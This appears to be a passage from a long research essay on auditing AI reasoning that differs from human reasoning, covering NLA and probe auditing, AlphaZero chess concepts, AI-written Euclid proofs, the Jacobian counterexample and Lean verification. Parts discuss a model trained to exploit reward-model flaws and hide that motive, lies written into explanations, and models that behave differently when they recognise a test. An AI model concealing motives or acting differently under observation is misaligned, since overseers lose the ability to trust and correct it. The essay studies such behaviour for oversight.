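On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe separated true claims about the chosen facts from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. Dingeto also edited descriptions to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87 percent of the score penalty that the lies would otherwise have caused, but the probe still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95. Without RECAP, the probe did no better than guessing on the edited descriptions.

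This is a much stronger check than reconstruction, because a probe's reading can contradict the text. But developers have to choose in advance which facts the model should keep readable, so they can only include facts they have thought of. Nobody could have chosen the two paths in Claude's addition, for example, before discovering them. A model trained this way may become easier to check on familiar matters while its unfamiliar reasoning stays just as hard to read.

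### When longer training hurts auditing

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested whether better reconstruction makes an NLA more useful to an auditor. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and evaluated them repeatedly over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Some of the tests covered information the model represents internally but doesn't report well. For example, Qwen usually guessed an essay writer's native language more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay itself. This is good evidence that NLAs can reveal information a model fails to use when asked. The advantage may not carry over to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essays alone.

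Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, scores kept rising on some tests, including finding a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal, and stayed flat on detecting the influence of a misleading hint. They fell on dating old books and on describing how the model had solved a math problem, although reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may drop useful information to make room for details that help the reconstructor more. A developer who stopped training at the highest FVE would have a worse tool for those last two tasks than one who stopped earlier.

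The mathematics result is harder to interpret than the one for books, whose dates are known. Qwen had to answer without written working, and a judge gave credit if the description contained a *plausible* method for the problem, such as a standard formula. The test therefore relied on a human reference, which the method being tested was designed to do without. The judge might have rejected an accurate description of an unexpected method or accepted a textbook method that Qwen never used. The falling score could mean that the descriptions became less accurate or only less conventional.

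### How far Anthropic relies on these tools

The best evidence that NLAs help auditors comes from a test in which the researchers knew the model's hidden motive. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI auditor then had to discover the motive without access to the training data. It succeeded less than 3 percent of the time without an NLA, even when it had other interpretability tools. Using an NLA raised its success rate to between 12 and 15 percent, though it still missed the motive in most attempts.

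NLAs are also limited by how much computation they take. An NLA writes hundreds of words for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic has used NLAs to investigate models before release, including Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now prioritises research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Tools that turn activations into text already underlie some monitors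 Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

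## Correct chess and mathematics reached by unexpected reasoning

People can often check that a chess move or a proof is good without knowing how a model found it. This makes chess and mathematics useful for studying alien reasoning, which reaches correct results by a route people would not have taken or expected. Researchers can first confirm that the model is right, then ask whether people can follow its reasoning. An odd heat map on an X-ray, by contrast, could always be a sign that the model made a mistake.

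### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores how the game might continue. It plays better than any person. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many of its internal representations correspond closely to human chess concepts, although nobody had programmed them in. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

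They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, that they could compare with the network's activations. Suppose AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another. If a concept motivated that choice, it should be more strongly present at each step of the preferred line. With *z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>* for the activation at step *t* of the preferred line and *z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>* for the worse one, they solved

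$$
\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t
$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero avoided. The method requires no human labelling. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions on which a stronger and a weaker version of it disagreed.

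Most of the resulting candidates were of no use, so they applied two filters:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
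2. **Novelty.** They extracted one set of building blocks from AlphaZero's games and another from grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's set reconstructed it better. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

Fewer than 2 percent of the candidates passed both filters. Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of those that passed to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world title. An earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Without being told what the concepts were, each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

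| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which invites Black to attack it by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up in the same place, but the pawn move has weakened the cover around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses if Black's pawn is still on h7. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

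Before seeing AlphaZero's move, a commentator asked to explain White's best move would probably have written about developing the bishop. An explanation of AlphaZero's move would have scored badly against that commentary, even though the move was stronger.

After the lesson, the grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where space matters more than material, but rejected its move in a later puzzle on the same idea because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes with that average and that mix of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which is still less than half the gain.

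The study had no comparison group that looked at unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the improvement could come from the grandmasters learning to expect counterintuitive moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems fair because it rests on only 51 puzzles.

### What the teachability filter leaves out

The filter keeps concepts that another network can learn from examples. It would have rejected a real concept that nobody could learn, so its results can't show whether AlphaZero has knowledge that examples can't convey, which would be the most worrying kind for an overseer. The 97.6 percent rejection rate doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas or patterns that fit only one position.

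The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design. A concept that is easy for it may be hard for a person, or the reverse. The study shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not how much of the rest they could learn. An overseer who saw only the concepts that passed would overestimate how understandable AlphaZero is.

Using puzzles also avoided the need to describe concepts in words. Schut and colleagues point out that any such description will resemble existing concepts, because the words already have meanings. The grandmasters learned from moves instead, and the right answer was the move AlphaZero chose.

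### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from the human ones

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct AI reasoning in mathematics departs from the human version. The researchers had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's starting assumptions, his definitions and the earlier propositions. The human version was the proof in Thomas Heath's English translation.

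They compared proofs by their citations, using IoU: the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that either cites. Proofs from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average overlap of 0.68 with one another and 0.37 with Heath. Some of the 0.68 is due to the runs coming from the same model, but proofs from different models were also more alike overall than AI and human proofs were.

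An AI judge then sorted the proofs, and two experts checked the errors it found and a sample of the rest. In the final Opus proofs, after the model had redone the faulty ones:

- 4.6 percent cited exactly what Heath cites.
- 68.2 percent followed the same path in more or less detail, for example by citing an assumption that Heath leaves unstated.
- 27.2 percent reached the result by a different valid route.

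The share of proofs that took a different route from the human one was 7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This share rose steeply with difficulty. Opus took a different route on 10 percent of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69 percent of those with the longest. If this holds beyond Euclid, a human reference will be least useful on hard problems, where people most need help judging the answer.

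The AI proofs tended to argue from first principles. About 40 percent of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent of Heath's. For Proposition 5.18, on proportions, the human proof assumes the claim is false and derives a contradiction using three earlier theorems. The AI proof verifies the claim directly from the definition of proportion. Both proofs are correct, and they share no citations. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems hardly changed its approach.

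Li and colleagues had only one human proof of each proposition, so they can't show how much two human mathematicians' proofs would differ. They also compared what the models wrote, which may not match the computation that produced it.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

The best example of an unexpected discovery that is easy to check came in July 2026 and concerned the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that take a few numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space near each point. Where it isn't zero, nearby inputs give different outputs, so the map is locally reversible. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

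On July 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample in three dimensions. The announcement, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It was a casual post on X, which Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* quotes in its headline. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the three inputs, the outputs are

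$$
\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}
$$

A short calculation confirms that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. For the second input, *F*<sub>3</sub> is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, and the other values follow from similar arithmetic.

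In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why the counterexample looks like a miracle. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,299 coefficients other than the constant term have to cancel. A general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the map's three polynomials have 360 in total. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map.

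An explanation followed within a day. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which bracket is the linear factor. A map that multiplies the two factors therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. If the two factors share no root and their scale is fixed, a small change to them can't turn one split into another. The map is then reversible locally but not globally, which the conjecture had ruled out.

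The hard part is cutting this map down to three dimensions while keeping its domain equivalent to ordinary space. This works for one of three types of slice. Tao checked it by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, takes a different approach to the map and identifies simple properties that explain which terms appear, but not their coefficients.

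All of this explains why the counterexample works but, like Claude's explanation of 36 + 59, doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. How the model found the counterexample doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false.

### What Lean certifies

Few results are this easy to check by hand. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The following month, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided ChatGPT in writing a complete version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. The proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics. Some of the code was poorly written, but this didn't affect its validity.

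de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, describes why people trust the result. Lean accepts a proof only if a small central program, the kernel, confirms each step. Anyone can export the proof and check it with separate software. An error in the model that wrote the proof, or in the rest of Lean, can't get a false step past a sound kernel. For the Jacobian counterexample, Lean checks appeared on the day of the announcement, and Ramos and colleagues verified it independently in another system, Isabelle.

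Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. If someone defined "reversible" to mean reversible near each point, Lean would accept a proof that the Jacobian conjecture is true, because the definition would have removed the difficulty. Reading the definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, but a mistake in them means Lean has certified the wrong statement.

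A Lean check also does not show that anyone understands the proof. The mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs and asked for a formal check. According to Lean (2026), the project behind the software, Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze wrote this proof without AI, so the gap between checking and understanding also arises with human proofs. A Lean proof does not record how its author found it either. A model could discover a theorem through one line of reasoning and write a different proof for Lean's kernel to check.

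### Why mathematicians separate solving from understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that it came about a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called that result, OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, a milestone.

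The medallists accept that AI now solves major problems, but they object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026) quotes a passage that calls solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. 刘's Chinese news report, *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！* (2026), gives the fullest account of the reasoning. A famous problem served as a landmark because whoever solved it had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified that idea, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it. An AI system that reports only whether a statement is true or false meets the benchmark without offering a new idea for mathematicians to discuss and simplify.

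In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides mathematical work into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb it, and building it into the standard theory. AI and Lean have sped up the first two. The others still depend on people, so Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear expert talk on a result shouldn't publish it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if software has verified it.

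Tao also warns against making proofs too easy to read. A human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows which steps are hard, but polished AI prose can make hard and routine steps look equally simple. Readers would probably rate the polished version higher and learn less from it, which is a problem for any grade based on how an explanation reads.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) agrees with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics, since it treats proof as a way to validate discoveries and denies that proving theorems is the main aim. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees about what follows, arguing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the meaning of understanding has changed before. For example, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups,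 even though it runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb.

Both sides can be right because they have different uses for a proof in mind. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof. A mathematician who wants to solve the next problem needs to understand the idea behind the proof, so one that people can follow is more useful. The medallists have a good reason to want human-like explanations, but that isn't a reason to doubt an answer that lacks one.

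### Must we assume that others reason as we do?

Long before AI, philosophers studied the related problem of working out from scratch what someone believes and means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) applies this work to machines. In Donald Davidson's 1973 version of the problem, the interpreter knows only how the person behaves. In David Lewis's 1974 version, the interpreter knows every physical fact about an imagined man called Karl and has to derive his beliefs, desires and meanings. In practice, many interpretations will fit the interpreter's observations, so the interpreter needs a rule for choosing among them.

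Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter should prefer readings on which the person is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in 1973, the principle of humanity, under which the interpreter should prefer readings on which the person's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in the way ours are.

In Grandy's example, a guest arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The man in view is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden. Under a simple principle of charity, we would take the remark as a true statement about the man in the garden, whom the guest has never noticed. The principle of humanity gives what is surely the better reading, that the guest made an understandable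 mistake about the man in view.

The principle of humanity works here because the guest sees and reasons much as we do. Scoring a model against a human reference assumes the same of the model, and the way Claude adds numbers shows that this assumption can fail. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a form of anthropocentric bias in which researchers deny that a model is really competent because its strategy differs from the human one. They argue that an unfamiliar method that works reliably should count as competence.

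The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Grandy offers a starting point for when evidence is thin, while Millière and Rathkopf object to a final verdict. An overseer can begin with the human-like hypothesis, which is reasonable given how many human concepts McGrath and colleagues found in a program that had never seen a human game. The overseer can then test the hypothesis and drop it if it fails, which avoids the bias that comes from accepting it untested.

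Chalmers wants interpretation to recover whole attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, because a list of active concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that records a system's most important attitudes over time. But Chalmers expects that everyday categories such as belief and desire may need refining for AI, and allows for states that don't have the form of a sentence. A log restricted to familiar categories would describe alien reasoning only by its nearest human equivalent.

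### What a mismatch shows

How strongly an overseer should suspect a model whose explanation looks wrong depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose that 60 percent of models reason as people do, 25 percent use shortcuts, and 15 percent are alien but correct. Explanations match the human reference 80 percent of the time for the first group and 10 percent for the other two. All these figures are invented. The chance that a model belongs to group *g* after a mismatch is

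$$
P(g \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{P(g)\,P(\text{mismatch} \mid g)}{\sum_{k} P(k)\,P(\text{mismatch} \mid k)}
$$

The calculation is easier to follow using counts out of 1,000 models. The lower half of the table shows the same calculation for a field in which correct reasoning that is unfamiliar to people is common.

| | Human-like | Shortcut | Alien but correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, first field | 600 | 250 | 150 |
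| Mismatches | 120 | 225 | 135 |
| Share of all mismatches | 25% | 47% | 28% |
| Models, second field | 400 | 150 | 450 |
| Mismatches | 80 | 135 | 405 |
| Share of all mismatches | 13% | 22% | 65% |

In the first field, a shortcut is the most likely single explanation of a mismatch, but the model is still slightly more likely to be sound than not. An overseer who rejects every model with a mismatch discards 255 sound models and 225 bad ones in the first field, and 485 sound models and 135 bad ones in the second.

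The mismatch doesn't help the overseer determine whether an unfamiliar model is using a shortcut or is alien but correct. In the first field, shortcut models outnumber alien ones by 5 to 3 both before and after the comparison, because the two groups match the reference equally rarely. More comparisons of the same kind would not change that ratio.

A match is more informative. In the first field, 520 models match and only 25 of them use shortcuts, so a match lowers the risk of a shortcut from 25 percent to about 5 percent. This is a strong case for judging explanations by human-likeness where most good models reason like people, assuming the explainer is faithful.

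To tell shortcuts from alien reasoning, the overseer needs a test that the two groups pass at different rates. Suppose 80 percent of shortcut models and 10 percent of sound ones fail when conditions change. If a mismatched model from the first field passes, the chance that it uses a shortcut drops from 47 to 16 percent. If it fails, the chance rises to 88 percent.

The Euclid proofs give a real figure to compare with the invented ones. Before Opus redid its faulty proofs, 1,331 of its 1,395 had citations that differed from Heath's, and experts confirmed errors in 26 of those, or 2 percent. Among only the proofs that took a different route or were wrong, the error rate was about 7 percent. On this task, then, a mismatch with the human proof was very weak evidence of a mistake. The rate could be higher elsewhere, because these theorems are ancient and probably familiar to the models, and the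 judge treated a proof as valid unless it found a specific fault.

### Checks that need no human reference

An overseer can test an unfamiliar model in at least four ways without asking whether it reasons as expected.

| Check | What success shows | Needs a trusted answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results | The answer is right | Yes, or a way to verify one |
| Predicting behaviour | People can anticipate the model | No |
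| Intervention | The model relies on what the explanation names | No |
| Teaching | People can use what the model knows | Yes, to score the learners |

**Checking results** is the best of these when it is possible. A valid proof establishes its theorem, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Most results come without a proof, though, and a good test record is evidence only about cases like those tested. Checks can also be expensive or come late, as when a patient needs a CT scan to confirm what a model found on an X-ray.

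We can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's behaviour. This requires only the model's outputs, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer. But a false explanation can pass the test. For example, Claude's false account of how it adds would pass on almost any sum. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently outside it.

Intervention can separate accounts that make the same predictions by changing something on which they differ. Schut and colleagues amplified the representations of known chess concepts inside AlphaZero and found that it solved more puzzles on the matching themes, so the network does use them. But researchers must propose a cause before they can test it, which is difficult when no one has imagined the reasoning. Unnatural inputs can also distort the result. Even a perfect intervention shows only what the model uses, not whether it is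 right to use it.

Teaching is the most demanding check on people's understanding, because the learner has to apply the idea to new cases. It is slow, requires experts, and misses ideas that nobody can learn. It also requires correct answers to score against. The grandmasters were scored on their agreement with AlphaZero, which is reasonable because AlphaZero's games demonstrate its strength. But if a teacher were persuasive and wrong, pupils who learned its mistakes would score just as well.

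All four are weakest when no one can check the result, as with advice on a policy whose effects will take decades. Teaching then shows only that people have learned to agree with the model. Prediction and intervention still work, but an overseer could use them to learn exactly which considerations drive a recommendation without knowing whether those considerations are the right ones.

One response is to test the model on similar problems with known answers. Chess players can do this for endgames with few pieces, where computers have worked out the result of every position. If a concept proves reliable there, that is some evidence that it is reliable in positions nobody can solve. The inference holds only if the model reasons the same way on both kinds of problem, which interventions can help establish. A model that can detect which of its answers people can verify could pass every such test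 and still be unreliable on the rest.

Another response is to break the recommendation into claims that people can check separately. They can often verify the facts and the arithmetic even if they can't verify the conclusion. This brings back a preference for reasoning that people can follow, such as a legible reasoning trace. The preference is justified here because people can assess only the steps when nobody can check the outcome. However, overseers will reject some good advice because they can't follow it, and they won't be able to find out how much.
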